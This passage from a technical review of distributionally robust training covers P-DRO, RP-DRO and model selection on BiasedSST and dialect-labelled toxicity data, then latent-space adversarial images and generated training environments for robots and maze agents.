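Practitioners usually save a classifier after every epoch and keep the version with the best average accuracy on validation data. On BiasedSST, this rule selected versions with a worst-group accuracy of 0%. The validation reviews contain the same misleading word, "so,", as the training reviews. A classifier that relies entirely on this word therefore scores 95% on average but gets every review in the rare groups wrong. Practitioners following the rule would choose it over a more robust version with an average accuracy of 84%.

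P-DRO selects its final classifier with a rule called Minmax, which needs no group labels. Training saves a classifier and an adversary at every epoch. Minmax computes each classifier's weighted validation loss under every saved adversary, then selects the classifier whose highest loss is lowest. To save storage, a variant keeps only the best classifier so far and compares each new one with it.

The penalty τ does not strictly limit the KL, so Minmax also discards adversaries whose estimated KL exceeds log 10, or 2.3 nats. An adversary that spreads all its weight evenly over a fraction α of the data has a KL of log(1/α), so the cutoff lets it select any tenth of the data but nothing smaller. Putting all the weight on one of the rare BiasedSST groups would give a KL of log 40, which exceeds the cutoff, but an adversary could still give such a group about 77% of the weight. Cutoffs between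 log 5 and log 20 all worked reasonably well.

On the validation data, Minmax without the cutoff selected classifiers with a worst-group accuracy of 25.2%. The cutoff raised this to 31.3%, and the version that needs less computation reached 32.2%. A rule that used the true group labels reached 51.0% from the same kind of training run. Training had therefore produced much more robust classifiers than the ones Minmax selected. The gap of almost 19 points between the rule with true labels and the best version of Minmax was larger than P-DRO's advantage over the tilt.

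### Toxicity detection across dialects

Michel and colleagues also applied P-DRO to toxic tweet detection, using two datasets to which nobody had added a misleading clue. DWMW17 contains 25,000 tweets labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, and FDCL18 contains 100,000 labelled as hateful, abusive, normal or spam. The researchers used an existing program to estimate whether each tweet's dialect was White-aligned, African American, Hispanic or other. Combining the four dialects with the labels gave 12 groups in DWMW17 and 16 in FDCL18. For evaluation, they merged groups with fewer than 100 test tweets.

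The table shows worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy. "With group labels" means that the settings and epoch were chosen using the groups in the validation data, but not those in the training data. Group DRO also used the groups during training.

| Method | DWMW17, no group labels | DWMW17, with group labels | FDCL18, no group labels | FDCL18, with group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
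| ERM | 53.19 / 69.44 | 53.15 / 69.64 | 19.57 / 81.56 | 34.07 / 78.78 |
| Exponential tilt | 54.13 / 70.54 | 49.41 / 58.53 | 17.54 / 81.20 | 43.13 / 69.51 |
| P-DRO | 69.06 / 69.69 | 63.05 / 63.07 | 30.25 / 79.91 | 47.61 / 74.82 |
| Group DRO | – | 74.50 / 65.79 | – | 55.23 / 72.43 |

The DWMW17 result without group labels is the best evidence for P-DRO. Worst-group accuracy rose by 16 points, with a standard deviation of only 1.7, and average accuracy did not fall. On FDCL18, the gain was 11 points, with a standard deviation of 10. Using group labels only to choose among ordinary classifiers gave a worst-group accuracy of 34.1% on that dataset, more than P-DRO achieved without group labels. On DWMW17, group labels made P-DRO's results worse, perhaps because accuracy estimates for small validation groups are noisy.

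Accuracy here means agreement with the recorded labels, which are themselves biased. A 2019 study by Maarten Sap and colleagues, summarized in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), found that annotators were significantly less likely to label a tweet offensive if they knew its probable dialect. P-DRO reweights tweets without correcting their labels, so it could raise worst-group accuracy by reproducing the annotators' bias more faithfully. Dialect also affects newer systems. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models, which score answers during chatbot training, were 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences on African American Language than on White Mainstream English.

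### Learning the weights without a generator

P-DRO trains a generator of whole texts but uses only the ratio q_ψ / q_ψ0 for each example. In *Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios*, Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig (2022) replaced the generator with a network trained to output this ratio directly. Their method, RP-DRO, is faster than P-DRO and also works on images. P-DRO was impractical for images because it needs exact probabilities, and the autoregressive image models that could provide them were too slow.

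The new adversary can be any network that takes an example and its label and returns a score f. Usually it has the same design as the classifier. In a batch of n examples, the weight of example i is

wᵢ = exp(fᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ),

so the weights add up to 1 and the adversary cannot raise the loss simply by making every weight larger. It maximizes

Σ wᵢ ℓᵢ − τ Σ wᵢ log wᵢ,

where the left-hand term is the weighted loss and the right-hand term penalizes uneven weights. Computing this takes one batch of real examples, with no reference model, reversed KL or running normalizer. The price τ is the only extra setting to tune. The drawback is that an example's weight depends on what else is in its batch. With one example per batch, its weight is always 1 and the method reduces to ERM. On BiasedSST, worst-group accuracy fell from 44.2% with batches of 64 to 37.5% with batches of 4.

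Results improved with RP-DRO, which does not use the generator. On BiasedSST, it reached 50.7% accuracy in the worst group and 86.6% on average, both better than P-DRO. On FDCL18, it reached 53.5% in the worst group, close to the 55.2% of group DRO with known groups. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy was 1.7 points, down from 10.1 with P-DRO, but average accuracy was three points lower. Part of the improvement may come from a change to Minmax, which now compared error rates instead of losses. Michel and colleagues found that this change helped consistently on BiasedSST, but they compared RP-DRO with their original P-DRO results, which used losses in Minmax.

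Results on the image datasets were more mixed. On Waterbirds, RP-DRO's worst-group accuracy was 73.5%, compared with 72.2% for the tilt, a difference well within the variation between runs. On CelebA, it was 55.8%, compared with 43.3% for the tilt and 40.3% for ERM. Group DRO with known groups scored 89.2% on CelebA, so most of the gap between ERM and Group DRO remained.

### Why a learned adversary helps

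For a given batch, the best possible scores would again produce the exponential tilt, so RP-DRO can improve on the tilt only if its adversary falls short of that optimum in a useful way. Some evidence suggests that it does. After one epoch on BiasedSST, Michel and colleagues looked at the tenth of the validation reviews with the highest weights. Positive reviews starting with "so," made up 26% of this tenth but only 2.5% of the data. They made up 9.2% of the tenth with the highest losses, which the tilt would emphasize. Many of the reviews with the very highest losses were hard to judge, such as one describing "an absurdist comedy about alienation, separation and loss."

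They also replaced some training labels with random ones. With 10% random labels, the average accuracy of the methods that weight examples by loss fell from roughly 85% to 65%, while RP-DRO lost about 5 points. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021), Michel's thesis, adds that RP-DRO's worst-group accuracy did suffer under noise. The design of BiasedSST may explain this. If 10% of the labels are random, about 5% of all labels are wrong. A negative review that starts with "so," looks like an example of a rare group if it is mislabelled as positive. About half of the examples in the rare groups would then be mislabelled, and an adversary that recognizes only the label and "so," could not tell them from the correctly labelled ones.

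The adversary also does not reach the tilt because it is never fully optimized. In a version of the two-domain problem, Michel and colleagues trained the adversary for several steps per classifier step. Accuracy in the worse domain fell as the number of steps grew, and fell further for larger adversaries. With 100 steps, training failed to converge even when both models were linear. Simultaneous updates were the most stable choice here, although they gave poor results in the unconstrained game.

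P-DRO's sensitivity to its settings also suggests that much of the restraint on the adversary comes from slow learning. At the usual τ of 0.01, a difference in loss of 0.1 multiplies an example's target weight by about 22,000, so the KL penalty hardly restrains the adversary. Changing τ tenfold in either direction altered worst-group validation accuracy by at most 5 points, whereas changing the adversary's learning rate tenfold cut it from 44.7% to 28.6% or 25.6%, depending on the direction. Relying on slow learning makes it hard to say which ambiguity set the classifier is robust to, and an adversary that stops short of the maximum gives no upper bound on the loss within any set.

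Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020) had already limited the adversary's capacity more directly, also without a generator. In *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, they trained a network to weight real examples based on their features and labels. A linear adversary worked best on their small datasets. A more expressive adversary can find smaller groups but is more likely to fit outliers. Their method still performed worse when labels were noisy.

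*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) restricts how much information the adversary can use about each example. Simple features such as an image's background fit within the limit, but a list of randomly mislabelled images does not, because they have no simple feature in common. Compared with CVaR, which can select any high-loss examples, this adversary raised worst-group accuracy from 75.5% to 86.3% on Waterbirds, from 64.7% to 80.9% on CelebA, and from 60.2% to 68.7% on a collection of online comments. Group DRO with known groups reached 91.1%, 88.4% and 70.0% on the same datasets.

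These results suggest that an adversary that only reweights examples must be limited to patterns that many examples share, but does not need to model the data. A small scoring network can meet this requirement with less computation than a language model. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) accordingly groups P-DRO with RP-DRO as methods based on likelihood ratios. Recent work has continued without generators. For example, in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the adversary gives more weight to groups of training prompts with high recent losses. A generator could add new examples, but P-DRO does not use that ability.

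### How long the weights keep their effect

Even well-chosen weights may have little influence on a large model by the end of training. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies methods that reweight examples during training, including most forms of DRO. For example, a linear model might predict θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with both parameters starting at zero, and train on a single example, x = (1, 1), with a target of 2. Every gradient step moves the parameters in the direction (1, 1), and the example's weight changes only the length of the step. Training therefore ends at θ = (1, 1) whatever the weight is.

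The same happens with many examples if the model has more parameters than there are examples and the inputs are linearly independent. Gradient descent can then reach only one set of parameters that fits all the data, so the example weights affect the parameters during training but not the final ones. Zhai and colleagues proved similar results for very wide neural networks, provided that the example weights converge and none shrinks to zero. Regularization (a penalty on complex models) helps only if it is strong enough to lower training accuracy substantially. This may be another reason P-DRO depends so much on choosing the right epoch.

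Reweighting has also failed to help in some experiments with real data. *Contextures* (2025) cites a large study in which it was no better than carefully tuned ERM on most datasets. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) uses χ²-DRO over individual examples to adapt TabPFN, a pretrained model for tabular data. Across five datasets, worst-group accuracy averaged 47.3% with equal weights and 37.1% with the strongest emphasis on high losses.

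Changing the loss function may preserve the effect of the weights. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) attributes the problem in classification to losses such as the log loss, which shrink exponentially as the classifier grows more confident in a correct answer. With losses that shrink more slowly, as a power of that confidence, the weights still affected even models large enough to fit every training example.

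## Image classifiers: searching a generator's latent space, and whether labels stay correct

P-DRO and RP-DRO train the classifier only on real examples. Researchers working on images have instead used generators to create new images. They search the generator's latent space for a code that decodes to an image the classifier misclassifies, and some then train the classifier on it. But nobody has labelled the new image, so the label it inherits may be wrong.

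### From pixels to codes

In ordinary adversarial training, the adversary makes a small change to the pixels of an image x. A latent adversary first encodes the image as z = enc(x), then changes the code:

maximize over ζ: ℓ(θ; dec(z + ζ), y), with |ζᵢ| ≤ η for every coordinate i

Here dec is the decoder, ζ is the change to the code, and η is the radius. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2018) solves this problem with gradient steps, which works because the loss gradient passes back through both the classifier and the decoder. The limit applies to each image separately, and each image keeps its label. In DRO terms, the adversary can shift the distribution only within a fixed infinite-order Wasserstein distance, measured between codes.

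The method relies on the manifold assumption, which is that realistic images lie on or near a surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a point in a space with 784 dimensions, but almost every such point looks like static. Handwritten digits vary in far fewer ways, such as slant, thickness and size. In practice, an image counts as "on the manifold" if the decoder can produce it. In the earlier example of two sensors that always agree, a decoder that turns z into (z, z) cannot produce the impossible reading (2, 1). How well a decoder excludes impossible inputs depends on how closely its surface matches the real one.

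Stutz and colleagues found that pixel-space adversarial examples leave the manifold. They built a dataset, FONTS, from the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces, randomly shifted, scaled, sheared and rotated, so that they knew the exact decoder. For each pixel-space adversarial example, they searched for the closest image this decoder could produce. They almost always got the original image back, so the change was nearly perpendicular to the manifold. A well-trained classifier has a low, flat loss along the manifold, so leaving the manifold raises the loss fastest. Latent adversarial examples were much harder to find, and they changed the content of the image, for example by removing the tail of an 8 or the collar of a pullover.

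### How a 4 turns into a 9

Suppose one latent coordinate z controls how far the top of a digit is closed. Digits with a negative z are 4s, and digits with a positive z are 9s. A classifier gives the label 4 a probability of 1 / (1 + exp(6z)), so it classifies every digit correctly. The adversary starts from a 4 at z = −0.5 and keeps the label 4.

| Radius | Code reached | Image | Loss with the label 4 |
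|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | a clear 4 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | −0.2 | a 4 with a narrow gap | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0 | halfway between 4 and 9 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.5 | a clear 9 | 3.05 |

With a radius of 0.3, the adversary makes a 4 that is harder to classify, and the classifier can learn from it. With a radius of 1, it makes a 9, and the loss is high because the classifier correctly recognizes the 9 while the label is still 4. Training on that image with that label would teach the classifier to call a 9 a 4.

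Now suppose the data contain equal numbers of 4s at z = −0.5 and 9s at z = 0.5. With a radius of 0.5, the adversary can move either class to z = 0. Whichever label a classifier gives the image at z = 0, the adversary can move all the digits of the other class there, so the worst-case error rate is at least 50%. This is the same bound as in the earlier case of swapped labels, even though every image here looks like a plausible digit.

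Searching for errors also magnifies the effect of rare generator faults, and more so as the classifier improves. Suppose a generator produces 10,000 images labelled 4, but 100 of them show 9s. A classifier with 99% accuracy will disagree with the label on 99 of the real 4s and on nearly all of the 9s, so about half of its apparent errors are really the generator's. At 99.9% accuracy, that share rises to about 91%.

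Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, used human judges to check whether generated images kept their intended labels. They used a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator is trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Their generator takes a class y as well as a code z. They started from a random code instead of an existing image, and minimized a loss with three terms. The first favors images that the classifier under attack gets wrong, and the second penalizes codes that move too far from the starting point. The third favors images that a separate classifier, trained along with the GAN, still recognizes as y. This third term protects the label only if the two classifiers make different mistakes.

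Song and colleagues generated 1,000 images of each digit to fool each of two classifiers. Both classifiers had mathematical guarantees against small pixel changes, but these do not cover entirely new images. Five crowd workers labelled or rejected each image, and the majority decided. The majority was right on 99.6% of real handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, but agreed with the intended label on only 86.6% of the images made for one classifier and 88.8% of those made for the other. For the digit 1, agreement was 48.3% and 57.3%. If these images were used for training with their intended labels, more than a tenth would therefore have a wrong or meaningless label.

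Human checks like this one can measure the problem, but they are hardly a practical way to solve it during training. Judging each of MNIST's 60,000 training images five times would take 300,000 judgments, and the new images the adversary makes as the classifier changes would need judging too.

### Separate generators and small radii

Stutz and colleagues count an image as an on-manifold adversarial example only if the classifier gets it wrong while the original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. Since nobody knows that distribution, they trained a separate generator for each class, a VAE with a GAN-style second network to sharpen its images. A generator trained only on 4s should have no latent codes that produce 9s. They set the latent search radius to 0.3 and trained classifiers on equal parts real and adversarial images.

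On FONTS, latent-space adversarial training with the exact decoder lowered ordinary test error considerably, especially when there were few training images. Learned generators preserved the benefit on FONTS and much of it on handwritten digits. The benefit diminished on clothing images and CelebA photographs, which are harder to generate. Random changes to the codes did not help, so the benefit depended on searching for hard images. Pixel-space adversarial training needed 1.5 to 2 times as much data to match the accuracy of ordinary training on FONTS. A realistic adversary can therefore improve ordinary performance instead of making the model over-conservative.

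Stutz and colleagues also tried a single generator for all classes, with the radius cut to 0.1 to protect the labels. Some images still crossed into another class, and test accuracy fell slightly below that of ordinary training on both FONTS and handwritten digits. The 4-and-9 example suggests why. A radius of 0.1 is safe for a 4 at −0.5 but not for an untidy one at −0.05, while a radius small enough for the untidy 4 would hardly change the clear one. (Wen and Yang, who also test on digits, limit the generator's training loss instead of the distance between codes.)

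Training a separate generator for each class is impractical when there are many classes. ImageNet, a standard benchmark of photographs, would need 1,000. Giving a shared generator the class as an input is more practical, but Song and colleagues did this and still got many bad images of the digit 1. No generator is necessary when the changes that keep the label correct are known. Stutz and colleagues let an adversary choose only how to shift, scale, shear and rotate each image, which restored the gains on both digits and clothing, but few real changes are as easy to specify as these.

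### Learning the allowed changes from pairs

Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the harmless changes from examples. They collect pairs of images, such as the same scene in clear weather and in fog, and train a conditional VAE to produce the changed image from the original and a code. The code needs to describe only the change, because the decoder already has the original. The adversary may then choose any image in

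S(x) = { g(u, x) : ‖u‖ ≤ ε },

where g is the decoder, u is a code rescaled so that typical codes follow a standard Gaussian, and ε is the radius. Because the decoder alters an existing image instead of drawing a new one, the results also avoid the usual blurriness of VAEs.

Wong and Kolter state two conditions for a good set. It should contain a close approximation of every real changed image, so that the adversary does not miss real changes. And random codes should give real changes a high probability, which makes the generator useful for ordinary data augmentation (adding altered copies to the training data). They prove that a low VAE loss implies both. For the first condition, the theorem guarantees a suitable code within the radius

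ε = B r + √(Σ Kᵢ),

where half the sum of the Kᵢ is an upper bound on the KL term of the VAE loss, r is a radius that contains most of the Gaussian's probability, and B is a constant that depends on the Kᵢ.

This guarantee is loose in practice. On small photographs with artificial blur, weather and digital corruptions, the average KL term was 69.3, so the square root alone is about 11.8 for a typical pair, which is larger than any radius used in the robustness tests (2.7, 3.9 and 10.2). Direct measurements are more reassuring, as the closest image in the set had an average error of 0.005 on test data, compared with 0.029 for random codes.

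The table gives percent accuracy on these photographs. "Worst case" is the accuracy against an adversary searching the learned set. Half of the real corruptions had codes within a radius of 3.9, and three quarters within 10.2.

| Training data | Clean images | Corrupted images | Unseen corruptions | Worst case, radius 3.9 | Worst case, radius 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 95.2 | 67.0 | 68.1 | 17.8 | 10.1 |
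| Real corrupted images | 90.6 | 87.7 | 85.0 | 37.2 | 17.8 |
| Random images from the VAE | 94.5 | 90.5 | 89.6 | 63.3 | 43.4 |
| Worst images from the VAE | 94.6 | 90.3 | 89.9 | 66.1 | 55.6 |

Much of the improvement came from the generator alone. Compared with random images, the adversary added less than three points at a radius of 3.9 and made almost no difference on ordinary corruptions. It made a large difference only at a radius of 10.2, where it added about 12 points. Clean accuracy fell slightly. The worst-case columns favour the VAE methods, though, because the test adversary searches the same set they trained on.

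The benefit of training on the worst images was less clear for changes in lighting. Wong and Kolter used a thousand scenes, each photographed under 25 lighting conditions, and trained a model to identify the material at each point. Compared with training on the real photographs, adversarial training raised worst-case accuracy at the largest radius from 27.1% to 35.4%, but lowered accuracy on real changes in lighting from 45.2% to 41.7%.

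Labels are more likely to stay correct here because both images in a pair show the same thing, so the VAE's training pairs contain no changes of class. But neither condition rules out false labels. A set containing every possible image would meet the first, and the second concerns random codes, whereas the adversary searches for unusual ones. The method also needs pairs, which are hard to collect for changes such as a move to a new hospital's patients.

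### What people see in diffusion-made images

Newer generators produce much better images, and an adversary no longer has to train its own. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), for example, searches the latent codes of a VAE taken from a pretrained diffusion model. However, better images do not ensure that labels stay correct.

*NatADiff* (Collins, French and colleagues, 2025) steers a diffusion model towards images that contain features of two classes, because natural photographs that fool classifiers often do. Part of the steering comes from a prompt that names both classes. The image should contain enough of the second class to fool the classifier, but a person should still assign it to the intended class. Increasing the weight on the two-class prompt from 0 to 0.5 raised the attack's average success rate against nine classifiers from 52.1% to 69.5%. But high weights also produced images that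 showed both objects, or only the wrong one. If an image shows only the wrong object and the classifier names it correctly, the attack still counts as a success, so some of the increase may not reflect real classifier errors.

Two standard automatic measures of image quality improved as the weight rose, so they did not reveal the false labels. Collins and colleagues found the false labels by looking at the images, and settled on a weight of 0.2. Each image took about 103 seconds to generate on a high-end graphics card. At that rate, generating one for each image in a training set of 50,000 would take about 60 days.

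Automatic measures of realism can also be wrong. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, asked 346 people to rate real and adversarial images from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). They tested three attacks based on diffusion models and three that change colours. None scored within 0.2 points of the real images, the margin for counting as equally realistic. The most convincing attack, a diffusion method, averaged −0.52, compared with 0.59 for the real images in the same test. The automatic measures ranked the attacks almost in reverse, and the attack that people found least convincing had the best overall score. Participants were not asked what the images showed, and an image can look edited and still have the right label.

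Labels can also stay correct almost every time. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) reports a human check of 5,400 adversarial images in which a secondary element, the carrier, delivers the attack and the main subject is meant to stay intact. Three people judged each image by choosing its primary subject from four options, and between 99.74% and 99.93% of their answers were correct. This format would detect a replaced subject but not an extra object in the background.

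Correct labels do not guarantee that training on the images will work. In *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026), clinicians judged that the altered X-rays often kept their diagnostic content. The classifier was scored by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.50 for random guessing. Adversarial training raised its AUROC to 0.49 when half the training images were adversarial and 0.54 when three quarters were.

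In some tasks, a latent search cannot make the label wrong. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) trains a detector to tell AI-made images from real ones. The decoded image is AI-made whatever latent code the adversary picks, so its label stays correct. Training on latent adversarial examples raised the detector's average score from 79.2 to 94.6, a much larger gain than pixel-space examples gave. Latent searches over robot environments also avoid the problem, because they have no class labels.

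Much recent work on ordinary classification uses the generator to supply data, not to find errors. The survey *Representation Learning in Diffusion and Flow-based Model* (2026) describes the main issue as whether synthetic images cover what the classifier is missing without adding label noise. It cites a method for filtering out edits that corrupt the label. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) adds diffusion-generated images to the training data, but the adversary still makes small pixel changes.

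TADA, a method from *Do We Need All the Synthetic Data?* (2025), chooses hard examples and generates images in separate steps. It finds the real images that the classifier is slow to learn, then has a diffusion model make variants of them, guided by both the class name and the original image. The diffusion model isn't optimized to make images that the classifier gets wrong, so it isn't pushed to turn a 4 into a 9, but this also means that TADA doesn't search for the worst case.

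## Generated training environments for robots and game-playing agents

A robot's control policy, which turns sensor readings into actions, can fail on an unfamiliar object just as a classifier can fail on an unfamiliar image. Researchers have therefore used generators to create harder training environments, such as objects for a robot arm to lift or mazes for a game-playing agent to cross. These environments can be impossible, like a maze with no path to the goal, or possible but unlike anything the policy will encounter in use. They can't be mislabeled as generated images can, because they have no class labels.

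### Searching for harder environments with a cost predictor

Ren and Majumdar (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation*, start from a set of training environments, such as 3D models of household objects, and add harder variants of them. Their method, DRAGEN, first trains a policy on the original set. It then repeats four steps, 30 times in their experiments:

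1. Run the policy in every environment in the set and record its cost on a scale from 0 to 1.
2. Train an autoencoder that gives each environment a code z, together with a small network h(z) that predicts the policy's cost from the code.
3. Pick some of the environments at random and change their codes by gradient ascent, so that the predicted cost rises.
4. Decode the changed codes, add the new environments to the set, and train the policy further on the larger set.

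The ambiguity set is a Wasserstein ball around the codes of the current environments. As with the Wasserstein adversaries described earlier, charging a price λ for movement splits the problem into a separate search from each starting code z₀:

maximize over z: h(z) − λ ‖z − z₀‖

DRAGEN needs the predictor h because the physics simulator, unlike an image classifier, is not differentiable. The simulator returns a cost, but not how that cost would change if a mug were slightly wider. The predictor supplies an approximate gradient, and works best when the cost changes gradually. Ren and Majumdar first trained it on whether the robot lifted the object, but the search then produced little useful variety. They switched to a cost based on the lowest friction at which the grasp succeeds, which has 11 possible values instead of two.

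DRAGEN also limits how steep the predictor can be. A function with a Lipschitz constant of L changes by at most L for each unit of distance. The training loss pushes an upper bound on this constant towards 0.04. At that value, raising the predicted cost by 0.1 requires moving the code at least 2.5 units, so environments with different costs must lie far apart. Another term in the loss keeps the codes small, because the autoencoder could otherwise satisfy the limit by spreading them all out. Together, the two terms should make distances between codes mostly reflect differences relevant to the task, such as an object's shape rather than its colour.

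The limit also means that, within a Wasserstein budget of ρ, the adversary can raise the average predicted cost by at most Lρ. This bound may not hold for the true cost if the predictor is wrong. The search produces easy environments that waste training time where h overestimates the cost, and it misses hard ones where h underestimates it. Running the policy in the new environments at the start of the next round can help correct these errors.

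These steps don't check whether a new environment is possible. Ren and Majumdar instead stop each search once the predicted cost has risen by a set fraction of its range over the dataset. In a pendulum task, training without generated environments gave a test reward of 0.73. Adding them raised the reward to 0.84 when the fraction was 0.2, but lowered it to 0.65 at 0.4 and 0.51 at 0.5. Ren and Majumdar attribute the drop to environments so difficult that training became unstable.

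They also note that an autoencoder is strictly "not a generative model but rather a representation model". DRAGEN therefore relies on staying close to existing codes to keep its results realistic. But each round starts from a set that includes earlier generated environments, so small changes can add up. In the pendulum experiments, DRAGEN adds 64 images per round to an original 200. After 30 rounds, the 1,920 generated images outnumber the originals almost ten to one, and some may lie far outside any single ball around the original data.

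### Results on pendulums and grasping

The pendulum carries a camera that faces a backdrop, and the policy has to swing the pendulum up and balance it using only this view. A reward of 0 corresponds to hanging still, and 1 to a policy that receives the pendulum's exact position and speed. In one version of the task, the backdrop is a handwritten digit. Ren and Majumdar trained on 200 images of each digit from MNIST and tested on another collection, USPS, whose digits are more cursive. The table shows the test reward averaged over seven digits.

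| Training images | Average test reward |
|---|---|
| Originals only | 0.67 |
| Originals with Perlin noise (smooth random patterns) | 0.68 |
| Originals and random changes to the codes | 0.68 |
| DRAGEN without the Lipschitz limit | 0.66 |
| DRAGEN without the penalty on large codes | 0.67 |
| DRAGEN | 0.73 |

Without the Lipschitz limit to structure its codes, DRAGEN's search for hard images did no better than ordinary training. Perlin noise slightly outperformed full DRAGEN on the digit 3, but when Ren and Majumdar gave that digit coloured backgrounds, DRAGEN scored 0.72 and Perlin noise 0.63.

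In another version, the backdrop shows a coloured ellipse whose position or size changes in the tests. DRAGEN had the highest reward in all four tests. With the ellipse farther from the centre, for example, it scored 0.58, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training. On backdrops like those in the training set, it scored slightly lower than ordinary training, 0.86 compared with 0.89.

For grasping, Ren and Majumdar trained on 255 simulated objects and tested on 205 others. They compared DRAGEN with two sources of extra, mostly unrealistic objects: random combinations of simple shapes, and EGAD, a published collection of objects of varying difficulty. They also tested three trained policies per method on a real robot arm, each with 40 common objects. The simulated test results are for a friction coefficient of 0.4.

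| Extra training objects | Success on training objects | Success on unseen simulated objects | Real grasps that succeeded, out of 120 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.0% | 74.8% | 101 |
| Random shapes | 86.6% | 81.4% | 108 |
| EGAD | 87.5% | 83.1% | 109 |
| DRAGEN | 91.1% | 87.7% | 116 |

The unrealistic objects improved performance on unseen objects but reduced it on the training objects. DRAGEN improved performance on both, so its policy was not over-conservative here. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of realism from that of targeting the policy's weaknesses, because Ren and Majumdar tested random changes to the codes only on the pendulum. DRAGEN took about six hours to train, compared with four without extra objects and eight with random shapes.

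### Unsolvable levels and regret

DRAGEN limits difficulty by stopping its search early. Researchers in reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards by trial and error, have developed a more direct way to avoid impossible environments. They call each maze or terrain a "level", and they call the automatic creation of training levels "unsupervised environment design".

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, studied an adversary that places walls, a starting point and a goal on a grid. If the adversary's reward is the agent's failure, its best move is to wall off the goal. The agent then scores zero whatever it does, and learns nothing. The remedy is to reward the adversary for the agent's regret, which is the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's own:

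regret(π, e) = max over π′ of V(π′, e) − V(π, e)

Here e is a level, π is the agent's policy, and V is the expected total reward, or score. Suppose the agent scores 1 − N/100 if it reaches the goal in N steps and 0 if it fails to reach it.

| Level | Best achievable score | Agent's average score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy maze | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.05 |
| Hard but solvable maze | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
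| Maze with the goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary that maximizes regret chooses a hard but solvable maze, where the agent has the most to learn, instead of the walled-off maze that an adversary minimizing the agent's score would choose.

Regret also changes which policy counts as robust. In an example from Dennis and colleagues, policy A scores 0 on both of two levels, while policy B scores 100 on one and −1 on the other. Maximizing the worst score selects A, which gives up 100 points on one level to avoid losing 1 on the other. Minimizing the largest regret selects B, because its largest regret is 1 and A's is 100.

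In practice, nobody knows the best achievable score on a new level. PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, estimates this score with another agent, the antagonist, which trains on the same levels. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best score over several attempts minus the main agent's average score. The adversary and the antagonist learn to increase this estimate, and the main agent learns to reduce it. If both the main agent and the antagonist fail on a hard but solvable maze, the estimate is zero, as it would be for an unsolvable one.

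On two difficult mazes designed by people, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40% and 18% of trials. Agents trained against a score-minimizing adversary succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random levels never succeeded. Dennis and colleagues proved that the main agent's largest regret is as small as possible if the game reaches a suitable equilibrium, but training may not reach one. In a later comparison on 12 mazes, PAIRED did worse than training on random levels, solving 59% on average compared with 64% (*Adversarial Environment Design via Regret-Guided Diffusion Models*, Chung, Lee and colleagues, 2024). Chung and colleagues found that PAIRED's generator ended up producing levels from only a small part of the possible range.

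Many later methods create levels at random instead of training a generator. They estimate the agent's regret on each level and replay those with the highest estimates. One such method, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to these levels, and solved 72% of the mazes in the same comparison.

Even exact regret can direct training to the wrong levels. Suppose that two mazes look identical from the start, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Going straight to the goal scores 0.9, and trying the wrong side first scores 0.7. Regret compares the agent with the best policy for each maze separately, so the score to match is 0.9 in both. An agent that has to guess will have an average regret of at least 0.1 over the pair. Once its regret is below 0.1 on every other level, the adversary keeps returning to these two mazes, although the agent can't improve on them and could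 still improve elsewhere. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed experimentally in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that learning can stall in this way. With their alternative, ReMiDi, the agent continues to learn on the remaining levels.

### Solvable levels from the wrong task

Choosing levels by regret does not exclude those that are solvable but irrelevant. In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) built a maze task to show this. The agent sees only nearby tiles and does not know where the goal is. Moss is more common near the goal and lava far from it, so a good policy looks for moss and avoids lava.

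An unrestricted generator can also produce solvable mazes in which these clues are reversed. An agent that follows moss does badly in these mazes, so its regret is high, but training on them teaches it the opposite habit. The problem resembles the earlier example of a data distribution and a copy with every label swapped. A policy that has only the clues to guide it can do well on either kind of maze, but not on both.

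Garcin and colleagues therefore give their method, DRED, 512 levels from the intended task. They train a VAE on these levels and generate new ones from codes that lie between the codes of two real levels. The agent tries each new level, and DRED discards any that it never solves. Of the rest, DRED keeps those on which the agent is worst at predicting its own future reward. It also uses this prediction error, rather than regret, to decide how often to replay each level. Early in training, the agent practises almost entirely on the original levels, and DRED gradually adds generated ones.

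More than 70% of the levels generated this way are solvable, although the VAE's training loss does not require solvability. Discarding levels that the agent never solves removes the unsolvable ones, but it also removes solvable levels that are still too hard for the agent, which an ideal regret adversary would keep.

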